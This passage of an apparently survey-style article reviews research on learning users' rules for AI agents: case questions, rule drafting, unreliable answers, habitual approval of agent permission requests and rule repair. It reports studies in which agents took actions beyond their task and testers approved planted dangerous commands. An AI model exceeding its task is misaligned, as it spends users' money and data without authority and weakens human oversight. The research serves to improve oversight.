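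Yes-or-no questions did better than the written paragraph in all three tasks, though in the bread task, with about 30 people per method, the difference could be due to chance. The gains were smaller and harder to distinguish from chance on a second measure, which ignores how confident the predictions are. Participants generally found answering questions less mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, especially when they only had to judge cases or answer yes or no.

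People who wrote paragraphs also overestimated how fully they had covered their views. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their coverage for stealing bread at 5.4 before they saw the test cases and 4.8 afterwards. For articles, the rating fell from 5.3 to 3.9. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". In the email task, the model's predictions were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information.

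These results support asking about cases, but they are weakest on the moral question about stealing bread. The researchers wrote the bread cases themselves, so the scores do not give an error rate for situations people actually face. Li and colleagues also had language models play the participants. The simulated results resembled those of real people for articles and email addresses but not for stealing bread, which is a reason to be cautious about testing moral rules with simulated users.

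### From a verdict to a written rule

Li and colleagues' system keeps the conversation, which GPT-4 interprets again for every new case, and never writes a rule. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (2026) finds that giving a language model a user's past data-sharing decisions as examples leads to unreliable and opaque reasoning. It proposes using rule-based logic instead to determine whether an earlier decision also settles a new request. A written rule has a similar advantage, because the user can read and correct it.

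Lee and Kahng (2025), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, describe a procedure for turning verdicts into written instructions for a language model. The home assistant could use much the same steps:

1. **Case:** On a Saturday night, the sister's employer asks where she is, because he wants her to cover a shift if she is nearby. She has not agreed to share her location.
2. **Verdict:** The user says that answering him would be unacceptable.
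3. **Reason:** The assistant asks why, and she replies that it is her sister's day off.
4. **Draft rule:** "Do not tell an employer where someone is on their day off."
5. **New test cases:** The assistant asks about a Saturday on which the sister is working, a day off on which the employer is checking that his staff are safe after a flood, and a day off on which she has agreed to be found. The user accepts all three messages.
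6. **Revised rule:** "On someone's day off, do not tell their employer where they are unless they have agreed or there is an emergency."

The working Saturday is a distinguishing case because it separates the draft from a rule against all Saturdays, which would also have explained the first verdict. The other two cases show that the draft was too broad. The assistant keeps all four verdicts and checks every later version of its rules against them.

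In Lee and Kahng's example, a bank's chatbot refuses to explain how to manage a credit score during a job search because it treats the question as one about employment. The user marks the refusal as wrong and either writes a reason or picks one of two that the system suggests. The system then writes three similar questions to test the reason, proposes a new line for the instructions, and runs the revised instructions on all the cases collected so far.

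To test the procedure, Lee and Kahng replaced users with programs that moderated a student forum and restaurant reviews using fixed if-then rules. When they left out the reasons and the similar cases, accuracy on 20 examples written by people rose only from 40.3 to 42.8 per cent, less than one extra example. They conclude that these two steps are valuable. In a separate study with 16 people, those who used the full procedure wrote more detailed instructions with clearer boundaries than those who used a simpler tool.

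A draft rule can look clear and still mean different things to different readers. For example, a user may consider a flooded basement an emergency when the model does not classify it as one. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) defines ambiguity that matters as disagreement about whether concrete actions comply with a policy, and uses a language model to write scenarios from pairs of policy versions. Feng, Cheong and colleagues' *PolicyPad* (2025) lets several people draft a policy together, and each can test how a language model behaves under it before they agree on the wording.

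### How far one verdict should reach

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, finds that commercial agents tend to make users choose between answering constant permission requests and letting an AI system decide. If users' verdicts became written rules, the agent could ask less often and users could still see what they had permitted.

The difficulty is deciding how many other cases a user's answer covers. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a study in which people set permissions for an imagined assistant, and reports that the same person would share a type of data, such as location, with one app but not with another. A yes for one app therefore does not support a general rule about sharing location.

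Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who did not work in software. Each judged two example actions in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. For each action, they chose whether an agent should go ahead, ask first or never do it. Thirty-five of them then set one rule for each category, 140 in total.

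In 66 of the 140 cases, the participant had given different answers to the two examples, so no single rule could reproduce both. In 22 cases, the participant had answered "allow" twice or "never" twice, but chose the matching rule in only 11 of them. An assistant that applied the repeated answer to the whole category would have been wrong in the other 11. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most decisions until the action came up.

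All participants then supervised an agent through a simulated day, in which seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the task called for, such as buying an airport lounge pass. People who had set rules blocked 40 per cent of these extra actions, while those who approved or refused every action themselves blocked 60 per cent. Most of the extra actions that went ahead for people with rules were ones they approved when asked. Yan counts an action as extra if the task did not need it, even if the participant was glad of it, so the lower figure does not show that the rules misrepresented what people wanted. "Never" rules also blocked 11 actions that the task did need.

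Yan suggests that the system propose narrower rules after several similar decisions. If a user keeps approving messages to one person, for example, the agent could offer a rule for that person and continue to ask about new recipients. Such a rule is closer to the day-off rule than to a rule about all messages, and the user still has to confirm it.

### When clarification helps

For a program to enforce a rule exactly, the rule must be translated into a formal language. Translation could also restore some of the guarantees of the earlier methods, since a program can search formal rules for cases on which they disagree. In *ABDA-NL* (2026), a language model turns a user's plain-English rule into a candidate formal one. The software rejects candidates with structural faults, such as references to rules that don't exist, and gives up after three failed attempts. It doesn't apply any rule automatically.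 Only a person or a test case can catch a well-formed rule that means the wrong thing.

Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Specifications*, tested whether asking questions first leads to better formal specifications. They used 189 programming tasks in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Each specification has a precondition, which states what inputs the program may receive, and a postcondition, which states what must be true of its output. One model asked up to three or up to ten questions and wrote a clearer description, which a second model or the same one then translated into Lean. In the four main versions of the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked the questions. These are the shares of tasks in which the specification was valid Lean and passed all the checks:

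| Model that wrote the Lean | No questions | Up to 3 questions | Up to 10 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.3% | 57.7% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.6 | 59.3% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.8% | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.5% | 64.0% | 60.3% |

The largest gain, 6.3 percentage points, came with up to three questions, but it is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from about zero to 12.7. The system solved 24 tasks it had previously failed and failed 12 it had previously solved. The other differences could easily be due to chance.

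Letting the system ask more questions did not reliably improve results. It asked an average of about seven questions when allowed ten, and about 2.6 when allowed three. With GPT-5.6, the higher limit improved results on the 81 advanced tasks but worsened them on the 108 basic ones, and the total stayed the same. With Claude Sonnet 5, success on advanced tasks fell from 51.9 per cent without questions to 39.5 per cent with up to ten.

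Much of the damage seems to have come after the questions, when the model translated the description into Lean. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 did everything, asking up to ten questions reduced the number of valid Lean specifications from 162 to 145, though the share of valid ones that passed rose slightly. The largest losses were in postconditions, where a longer description gave the model more to get wrong. But clarification could also supply a missing condition. In one task, the new specification required a non-empty input list, and a check that had failed then passed.

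The answers came from a language model that could see the correct specification and the tests. Allaham and colleagues note that the model may have been more precise and consistent than an ordinary developer. A user working out what she thinks about her sister's location has no correct specification to consult. The experiment therefore shows that a system's results can get worse even with well-informed answers, but it doesn't show how much people's answers would help.

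### What goes wrong, and how tests reveal it

A language model that writes its own questions can easily write ones it learns little from. For example, nearly any plausible set of rules would forbid giving a stranger a child's exact address at night, so a user's answer that this is unacceptable eliminates almost none of them. Lee and Kahng compared three ways of generating cases by how often the cases exposed a mistake in the current instructions. Typical cases exposed one 3.1 per cent of the time, cases designed to make the model fail 49.7 per cent, and cases aimed at unclear parts of the instructions 63.5 per cent.

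Rules learned from easy cases do well on easy held-out cases, meaning cases the system set aside for testing. On typical cases alone, Lee and Kahng's starting instructions would have looked about 97 per cent accurate, but in their other experiment, the starting instructions were right on only 40 per cent of the examples from real people. If the same model writes both the questions and the test, the result may be a poor measure of how the rules handle difficult requests. Designers can include borderline cases from another source and report accuracy on them separately.

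The wording of a question can also push the user towards an answer. In one of Allaham and colleagues' dialogues, about finding the longest opening sequence that two lists share, the model offered two ways to define "longest". The simulated developer said one was fine. When the model then asked an open question about what the specification should contain, the developer described a third way. In another dialogue, the developer accepted the first of three suggested wordings and added that the others would also be fine if they were equivalent. A system that recorded only the first choice would have recorded a preference the developer did not have.

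Earlier questions can also affect how people answer later ones. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) asked participants about their privacy concerns before showing them an assistant's data requests, because earlier research had found that such questions can make people more cautious. Li and colleagues found no sign that conversations with their model changed how participants later judged the test cases. This is some evidence against lasting effects, but a leading question could still have distorted a participant's answer to that question.

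If the home assistant asks a user whether it may "reveal" her sister's whereabouts to the sister's boss, the user may refuse. She might accept the same message if the assistant asked whether to "let the manager know" which district her sister is in. The learned rule will then be too strict, and most of its errors on neutrally worded held-out cases will be rejections of outcomes the user would accept. Held-out cases with the same loaded wording would hide the problem, because the user would refuse those as well. Presenting some cases in two wordings, to different people or at different times, can show whether the wording matters.

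Finally, the model may write down more than the user told it. In an example from *EDGEGEN* (2026), a language model extracting rules from a baggage policy wrote that passengers must not exceed their free allowance, although the policy let them pay 50 dollars for each additional bag. The home assistant would make the same kind of mistake if it turned "it's her day off" into "do not tell employers where anyone is outside working hours". That rule would fit the Saturday verdict but fail on held-out cases about weekday evenings, if the user accepts those messages. The errors would be concentrated in the cases that the model had added to the user's answer.

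A held-out test can miss an invented reason if the rule still gives the right verdicts. After the dialogue about the longest shared sequence, the model wrote that the developer had chosen a formulation because it was simpler in one technical respect. The developer had given no such reason, but the specification passed every check. The error would matter only if someone later relied on that reason to settle a new case. To find invented reasons, the user or a reviewer has to compare the summary with the original answers. This comparison also helps when a rule fails a test. If a model predicts the user's verdict correctly from the conversation but not from the written rule, the error is probably in the summary.

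## Answers that are mistaken or unstable

Comparing a summary with the user's answers can reveal what a model has invented, but it can't reveal mistakes in the answers themselves. One wrong answer can permanently remove the target rules from the version space, because later answers can't restore a deleted candidate.

In the earlier example, seven combinations of employer, no agreement and night remained as possible prohibitions after the user rejected the message to her sister's employer. Suppose her rule is "not to an employer without agreement". The assistant asks whether it may answer an employer's request during the day without agreement. She reads the question in a hurry and says yes, which eliminates three candidates, including her own rule. She then correctly accepts an employer's request at night with agreement, and a friend's request at night without it. Only "not to an employer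 at night without agreement" remains. It fits all her answers, so the assistant has no sign of her mistake and will answer employers' daytime requests for her sister's location even without agreement.

### Weighting candidates instead of deleting them

The table-setting robot described earlier kept a probability for each candidate, and an assistant can do the same with yes-or-no verdicts. Let η be the chance that an answer is wrong. After each answer, the assistant multiplies the weight of every candidate by

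1 − η if the candidate agrees with the answer, and η if it disagrees,

and then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. If η is zero, this is the same as deletion. If η is one half, all the weights shrink equally and the answer teaches the assistant nothing.

Suppose that η is 0.1 and the seven candidates start with equal weights. The user gives the same three answers as before, and the assistant then returns to the question she misread:

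| Answers so far | Her rule | Her rule, but only at night | The other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first three, including the slip | 8.1% | 73.0% | 18.9% |
| She says no to the misread question | 40.7% | 40.7% | 18.6% |
| She says no to it again | 73.6% | 8.2% | 18.3% |
| She says no a third time and repeats her other two answers | 96.4% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

After three answers, the assistant still gives the wrong rule the highest probability. If it must be 95 per cent confident before it acts, it keeps asking and reaches the right rule after eight answers. An answer that is wrong a tenth of the time carries at most 0.53 bits of information, so a system that must be nearly certain needs about twice as many answers as the counting argument suggests.

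### Slips and misunderstandings

The simplest protection is to ask each question three times and follow the majority. If each answer has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8 per cent. The assistant can skip the third question when the first two answers agree, which brings the average down to 2.18 questions per case. In the six-question method for finding one prohibition, the chance of at least one wrong verdict falls from 47 to 16 per cent, and the user answers about 13 questions instead of six.

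This works only for slips. If the user thinks "location" means the town when the message would give the street, she will make the same mistake every time. Asking again then makes the assistant more confident in the wrong verdict. If it treats three identical answers as independent, it calculates odds of 729 to 1 that they are right. If it instead allows a 5 per cent chance that she persistently misunderstands the case, the odds cannot exceed 19 to 1, however often it asks.

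The assistant has to change the question to find a misunderstanding, because a user who misunderstood it could give the same answer again. It can describe the case in other words, ask about a similar case or ask for the user's reason. Repeating the question would also fail to expose an answer given to gain an advantage, but that problem is part of choosing outcomes for several people.

### The same kidney patients, ten times over

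The 10 per cent figure was an assumption. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured how often people depart from their usual answer to a moral question. They showed participants two fictional patients and asked which should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in such things as the years of life they would gain, how long they had waited and how many people depended on them.

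Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, three chosen to be easy and three to be controversial. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered their features to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise. They analysed 19 participants in a first study and 52 in a second, leaving out those who had answered fewer than half the questions.

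In the larger study, people gave their usual answer to the easy pairs at least 99 per cent of the time. For the controversial pairs, 12 to 14 per cent of answers went against the person's usual choice. (The paper's abstract gives 10 to 18 per cent across both studies, slightly above the figures in its tables.) Two answers from the same person to the same controversial pair would differ more often than this, about a fifth of the time, going by the reported averages and spread. Only five of the 52 participants answered every repeated pair consistently.

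Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes, because on the controversial pairs people took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones. The number of differences between the patients didn't matter much either. One pair differed in all five features and still got the same answer 99 per cent of the time. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant put on each feature, and the best predictor of an unstable answer was that these weights made the two patients nearly equal.

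These participants had to choose which of two patients should get a kidney. A person who would accept either outcome might choose differently on different days without changing their standards. The closest evidence on verdicts about a single case comes from earlier work that Boerstler and colleagues cite. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked participants whether someone should sacrifice some people to save others, and between 8 and 20 per cent switched between "should" and "should not".

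### When well-chosen questions stop helping

A system that picks informative questions will tend to ask about borderline cases, because the answers show where a person's boundary between acceptable and unacceptable lies. Her answers are also least reliable in those cases. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues argue that active learning, in which the system chooses its own questions, depends on assumptions that moral judgements may violate: the person's standards stay the same, the rule language can express them, and her answers are not too noisy.

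They tested this on simulated people, most of whom scored each option by adding up weighted features and preferred the higher score. The system asked up to 50 comparisons and then predicted the answers to 1,000 new ones. One method asked about the pair closest to the current boundary between the two answers. A Bayesian method asked about the pair whose answer would tell it most about the person's preferences. Both competed against random questions:

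| Problem | Where choosing questions helped | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| The person's weights change partway through | With five features, the Bayesian method often overtook random questions within 10 to 20 more answers | With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 answers, both methods often did no better than random questions, or did worse |
| The rule language is wrong | When only a few features affected each other's importance | When many did, or when the system lacked many of the features |
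| Noise is added to the scores, so close calls can flip | The Bayesian method stayed ahead even with a lot of noise | The boundary method lost its lead as noise grew |
| The weights vary from one question to the next | Only when they varied very little | In almost all other conditions |

A system that chooses its questions uses early answers both to learn the rules and to decide what to ask next. If the person's standards then change, its records contain outdated answers, and it keeps asking questions based on them. A system that asks random questions also has outdated answers in its records, but they don't affect what it asks next.

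Whether this matters in practice depends on the kind of noise in real people's answers, and the kidney data give some reason for concern. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6 per cent of possible pairs, and models of two different people agreed on 73.4 per cent. Two models of the same simulated participant, who followed one fixed rule throughout, agreed on 88.6 per cent. The lower agreement for real people suggests that their weights shift between sessions, which is the kind of variation that active learning handles badly.

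Still, the case against active learning rests on simulations, and Keswani and colleagues call for studies that put both kinds of question to real people. They suggest adjusting the method by ignoring the first few answers or giving older ones less weight, if the designers know that a person's views are still forming. But giving old answers less weight might make the home assistant lose a rule about emergencies simply because no emergency had come up for two years. Mixing some random questions in with the chosen ones seems safer, since the random ones also test the rules on cases that the system would not have picked.

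### The place and wording of a question

Boerstler and colleagues shuffled the order of patients and features, so order may have caused some of the changes they found, and their results don't separate its effects from other causes. They also cite a study by Chan and colleagues in which people's judgements about kidneys varied with the kind and source of the feedback they had received.

In an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's coding agent, which asked for permission before running commands. At some point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the requests on the screen. Testers refused it only 13.6 per cent of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

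The way a request is described also matters. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests that look harmless by themselves. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file, which it has filled with the individual invoices. Eighty volunteers each judged six unsafe requests and six harmless ones, in one of four formats:

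| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

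Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last step changed only how the facts were presented, and its effect is uncertain. The adjusted estimate is 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95 per cent interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. The sessions lasted about 20 minutes, so they don't show whether people would keep reading the longer format after a month.

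### Approving out of habit

Anthropic reports that people approve 97 per cent of the coding agent's permission requests in ordinary use. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the rate alone doesn't prove that anyone is careless. But the same users reject 39 per cent of the agent's proposed plans, and many testers approved planted commands they should have refused. Anthropic was arguing for its own automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers were also working in a test environment, where they had less to lose than people working on their own projects.

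Other evidence is consistent with this but doesn't show how much of the approval is habit. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64 per cent often approved at least one type of agent action without looking at it closely. The share was nearly the same, 61 per cent, among those who reviewed the agent's code carefully. It was higher among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70 per cent) than among those who didn't (43 per cent).

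*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second, while reviewers wrote fewer comments. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months. The reviewers may have stopped looking closely, or they may have learned that the agents' code was good enough. Yu and colleagues favour the first explanation because the number of comments fell, but they did not measure whether the code itself improved.

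Because users approve requests out of habit, a system that learns from permissions needs to assume different error rates for a yes and a no. In the figures from Hossain and colleagues, a yes multiplied the odds that a request was harmless by only about 1.7 with the short description and about 3.6 with the fullest format. A no multiplied the odds that the request was unsafe by about 5.4 in both formats. An assistant that gave both answers the same weight would learn rules that are too permissive, and the error would grow as the user tired.

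For similar reasons, *Let the Agent Do It?* advises against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. It also distinguishes refusing one action from refusing a whole approach, so one refusal shouldn't automatically become a broad prohibition. Asking at the last moment also does little to protect users if they nearly always agree. In Yan's study, 148 extra actions went ahead under participants' own rules, and participants had approved 133 of them when asked.

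### An error or a change of mind

Suppose the user accepts a daytime message to her sister's employer in March and rejects the same message in June. If one of these answers was a mistake, the assistant should keep both, let them shift the weights in opposite directions, and ask again. But if she has thought about it and changed her mind, the March answer correctly records a standard she no longer holds. The assistant should then follow the June answer and check her earlier answers on similar cases, which may be out of date for the same reason.

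The assistant can't distinguish these readings from two answers, but it often can from a longer record. Suppose she says yes three times and then no three times. If her standard never changed and she slips 10 per cent of the time, the probability of this exact sequence is 0.9³ × 0.1³, or about 0.0007. If she changed her mind after the third answer, the probability is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. The second figure is 729 times the first, so even if the assistant had initially given such a change only a 1 per cent chance, it should now favour that explanation by about 7 to 1. Her reasons can also help distinguish the two, since "My sister told me she hates this" supports a change of mind, while "Sorry, I misread it" shows that she made a mistake.

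If her answers keep alternating, she may have no settled view. The definition of the target rules assumes that she would give a settled verdict on every case, which may be false for close calls. More questions would then only measure her indecision. The assistant should leave the case undecided and hold the message back unless she approves it on the day. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the people affected by a decision care about it even when the person judging is indifferent, and here the person affected is her sister.

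### Checks that a household could tolerate

Nobody will answer every question three times, so the assistant has to choose which answers to check. Surprising ones are the best candidates. Suppose it is 95 per cent sure that the user will reject a message, and she accepts it. With a 10 per cent error rate, the chance that her yes is a slip is

(0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 0.68.

The assistant should therefore ask for confirmation before it lets an answer overturn much of what it has learned. Simply asking "Are you sure?" may achieve little. In the larger kidney study, a window told participants which patient they were about to choose and let them go back, but they went back in fewer than 2 per cent of trials. It would probably help more to remind the user of her earlier answer and say what would change, for example, "You refused a message like this last week. Should I now tell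 employers where your sister is during the day?"

If the assistant rechecks only surprising answers, it will miss slips that match its expectations. It should also repeat a few ordinary cases, chosen at random, some days later and with the details in a different order. It can then estimate the error rate from how often the two answers disagree. If slips are independent and occur 10 per cent of the time, two answers to the same case will disagree 18 per cent of the time. This estimate doesn't include misunderstandings.

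Reversing the question can expose a habit of saying yes. The assistant sometimes asks "May I send this?" and sometimes "Should I hold this back?" A user who says yes to both about the same message has misread one question or stopped reading. The assistant can also ask again, as a test, about a message she has firmly refused before, provided she knows that such tests occur and that nothing will be sent whatever she answers. If she approves it, her other recent approvals deserve less weight. Yu and colleagues suggest rechecking long runs of approvals and taking turns as reviewer, and a household with two adults could do both.

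An "I cannot tell" option keeps guesses out of the record. When the user chooses it, the assistant leaves the weights unchanged and asks what she would need to know. If she names a missing detail, such as whether there is an emergency, the assistant can add it and ask again. If she has all the details and still can't decide, the case is probably borderline. A tired user can also choose the option to avoid thinking about the question, but skipping a question does less harm than recording a careless yes.

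## Revising the rules when an answer contradicts them

Once the assistant has confirmed that a surprising answer is neither a slip nor a misunderstanding, it has to change its rules. A system that keeps several candidate sets of rules can switch to one that fits all the answers. But many systems have only one set, written by a designer, a user or a language model, and they must repair it without breaking the parts that work.

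### Ways to repair one rule

Suppose that the assistant's rule is "do not send the location when an employer asks and the person has not agreed". The sister is injured while driving between two building sites, and her employer asks where she is so that he can direct the ambulance. She has not agreed to share her location, so the rule forbids the message, but the user says that sending it is acceptable.

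The same rule can also be too lenient. If a friend asks late at night for the sister's exact address, the rule doesn't apply, but the user may reject the message because her sister has not agreed. These are the main repairs:

| Verdict | Repair | Example | Earlier verdicts to recheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected yes | Add an exception | "…unless there is an emergency" | Rejected requests from employers in an emergency |
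| Unexpected yes | Narrow a condition | "…when an employer asks at night" | Rejected requests from employers by day |
| Unexpected yes | Delete the rule | Employers no longer need agreement | Every rejection that only this rule explains |
| Unexpected no | Widen a condition | "…when anyone asks" | Accepted requests from other people without agreement |
| Unexpected no | Add a rule | "No exact address at night without agreement" | Accepted messages that the new rule would forbid |
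| Either | Add a missing feature | Whether the asker is trying to help | Every verdict that the new feature might explain |

Adding an exception, narrowing a condition or deleting a rule makes the rules more lenient, so these repairs can contradict only the user's earlier rejections. Widening a condition or adding a rule makes the rules stricter, so these repairs can contradict only her earlier acceptances. The assistant can check for contradictions itself by applying the repaired rules to the cases she has already judged. It needs to ask her only if a repair that otherwise looks right contradicts one of those answers.

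Adding a new feature takes more work because the old records don't contain it. The assistant could work out the day of the week from the date of a request, but it would have to ask the user whether an employer had been trying to help. It must also recalculate any verdicts it deduced from the old rule without asking her, since those verdicts are not evidence for the rule.

Often several repairs fit the user's answers. Suppose the user once rejected a message answering a night-time request from the sister's employer, when there was no emergency and the sister had not agreed. That rules out deleting the rule. If the assistant instead adds one of its six features as a condition, it must choose one that was absent from the ambulance case, which leaves "minor", "night" and "no emergency". Adding "minor" would allow the message the user rejected, because the sister is an adult. To decide between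 the other two, the assistant can ask about a message telling the employer where the sister is by day, without her agreement and with no emergency. If the user rejects this message, the exception should be for emergencies.

### Finding the smallest change

*Normative Design using Inductive Learning* (Corapi, Russo and colleagues, 2011) automates the search for a repair. It uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that finds general logical rules from examples and background knowledge. A designer supplies use cases, each with a sequence of events and the verdicts the rules should produce. If the current rules produce different verdicts, the program looks for a revision that fits all the use cases.

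It can delete a rule, add a rule with no conditions, add a condition to a rule, or remove one. The distance c(T, T′) between the old rules T and the new rules T′ is the smallest number of these steps that turns one into the other. The program looks for

the T′ with the smallest c(T, T′), among all permitted sets of rules that fit every use case.

If the rule is "birds fly" but in a use case a penguin does not, adding the condition "not a penguin" repairs the rule in one step. To find such changes, the program gives every condition an off switch and every rule an empty exception to fill in. It then searches for the smallest combination of switches, exceptions and new rules that produces the expected verdicts.

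A small change is more likely to preserve what the designer got right, but the number of steps doesn't measure how much behaviour changes. In the location example, adding an exception for emergencies takes one step, and so does deleting the whole rule. Only the earlier rejection prevents the deletion. Corapi and colleagues note that designers can give the steps different weights, so a designer could make deletion count as a larger change.

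The form of an exception also matters when information is missing. The program's logic treats "not an emergency" as true unless there is evidence of an emergency. So if an employer gives no reason for asking, a rule with this exception still forbids the message. A rule that applied only when the assistant had evidence that there was no emergency would allow it.

The paper's main example is a file-sharing system. Each participant starts with some blocks of a file and has to share one before downloading another, except for VIPs, who can download freely. The designer's use case contains six downloads, and only the last, by Alice, should break the rules. But the starting rules have three faults: they lack the exception for VIPs, they don't define misuse, and a mistyped variable makes one rule apply only to people who download from themselves.

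The program's first revision added the VIP exception but deleted the mistyped condition instead of correcting it. The rules then treated everyone as downloading any block that anybody held, which produced unwanted violations at every moment. This revision still satisfied the use case, because the designer had ruled out only a few specific violations. When the designer looked at the full list of violations and specified that only Alice's last download should count as one, the program corrected the variable in the mistyped condition. It also learned a rule defining misuse, which the revised use case mentioned. The search took 23 seconds.

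The same problem could arise in a household. If a user approves a message that the rules forbid, the smallest repair to the rules may also permit messages she has never considered. The assistant should therefore show her some cases where the old and new rules give different results before it adopts the repair.

Corapi and colleagues show that their method eventually reaches the intended rules in what they call an ideal case, where the language can express those rules and the designer supplies every use case. The search slows as the number of rules, moments and possible conditions grows.

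### A robot that may be wrong about the facts

A verdict can contradict correct rules if the system has misunderstood the situation. For example, the user may reject a message because her sister has withdrawn an agreement that the assistant still has on record. The assistant should then update the record and leave the rules unchanged.

The robot in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) has to consider this possibility because it is often unsure who owns an object. It learns rules such as "do not throw away anything that somebody owns" from people, who can either give a verdict on one object ("Don't throw this wallet away") or state a rule directly ("Don't touch dirty things").

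When a person forbids an action on an object, the robot starts with a rule that forbids the action on every object. It then adds conditions, such as the owner or the colour, so that the rule still covers this object but as few permitted objects as possible. When a person permits an action that a rule forbids, the robot looks for a description that fits the object involved and few forbidden ones, then exempts all objects that match the description from the rule.

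The robot also checks directly stated rules against earlier verdicts, and may narrow a rule to fit them but doesn't widen it. Tan and colleagues reason that people leave out details that are clear from the context, so "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean "while I'm using it", but it almost never means that nobody's things may be touched. An assistant could treat "because she's a minor" the same way and look for accepted messages about minors before turning the user's reason into a rule.

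If a person stops the robot from throwing away an object that it thought had no owner, either its rules or its beliefs about ownership could be wrong. The robot uses a simple cut-off. It revises the rules only if more than 10 per cent of the verdicts it has received conflict with them. Otherwise, it keeps the rules and updates the probability that the object has an owner:

P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) · P(owned) / P(forbidden).

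Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.2 to a red mug belonging to someone, and the user then says that throwing the mug away is forbidden. If the robot's only rule forbids throwing away owned objects, P(forbidden) is also 0.2, and the answer raises the probability of ownership to 1 × 0.2 / 0.2 = 1. If another rule forbids throwing away anything red, P(forbidden) is already 1, so the probability of ownership stays at 0.2.

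The cut-off keeps one odd verdict from changing the rules, but it would work badly for the home assistant. Emergencies might never make up 10 per cent of its verdicts, so it might never learn an exception for them. The robot at least stores each verdict and checks it before acting on the same object again. That works for somebody's favourite pencil, which the robot may handle many times, but an assistant will rarely face exactly the same emergency twice.

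Tan and colleagues tested the robot's learning in simulations with 20 coloured blocks and three possible owners. There were three rules to learn: not to throw away owned blocks, not to pick up one particular owner's blocks, and not to collect red ones. In the noisy condition, the robot was only 40 to 80 per cent certain who owned what. These are the shares of permissions that the learned rules predicted correctly, averaged over 100 trials:

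| Share of verdicts provided | Ownership known | Ownership uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.5% | 88.9% |
| Half | 94.5% | 84.2% |
| A quarter | 78.7% | 76.1% |

(The paper's description of the experiment gives 75 per cent for the middle condition, but its results give 50.) A robot that assumed everything was allowed would have been right 58.3 per cent of the time. The noise affected only the robot's knowledge of ownership, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method copes with mistaken verdicts. With a quarter of the verdicts, the learned rules were also much worse at identifying prohibitions than their accuracy suggests. Their F1 score, which falls when rules miss real prohibitions or forbid allowed actions, was about 0.52 out of 1 whether or not ownership was certain.

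In another simulation, the robot had to learn the rules while throwing away every block it was allowed to. It made an average of 6.3 mistakes, compared with 15 for a robot that assumed everything was allowed. Whenever nobody corrected it, it stored its prediction as correct. This was safe in the simulation because the instructor corrected every mistake, but in a household, a mistake may go uncorrected because nobody noticed it.

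### Rules that come with exceptions

Some rule languages build exceptions into the basic form of every rule. Developers of care robots and other machines that work around people use one such language to write social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) requirements. Its rules have the form "when this happens, then do that, unless…". For example, a care robot should open the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed. A rule can also set a deadline. The assistant's rule might read, "When an employer asks for someone's location, then refuse within one minute, unless the person has agreed or there is an emergency."

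A repair to one rule can still cause trouble with another. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, describe a tool that checks a set of rules for five faults:

- **Conflict in every situation:** whenever a rule applies, following it breaks some rule.
- **Conflict in some situations:** a rule can usually be followed, but in certain circumstances it leads to a conflict.
- **Redundancy:** removing a rule would not allow any additional behaviour.
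- **Excessive restriction:** the rules make some desirable behaviour impossible.
- **Insufficiency:** the system can follow every rule and still do something undesirable.

The tool translates the rules into logic, and a solver searches for a situation that would reveal the fault. In one example, a care robot must call the emergency services when the smoke alarm sounds, but another rule prevents the call if a person is lying on the floor and has not consented to it. The solver finds the situation in which the alarm sounds while a person who has not consented is lying on the floor. The solver can also look for behaviour that one rule forbids but the others allow, and if there is none, that rule is redundant.

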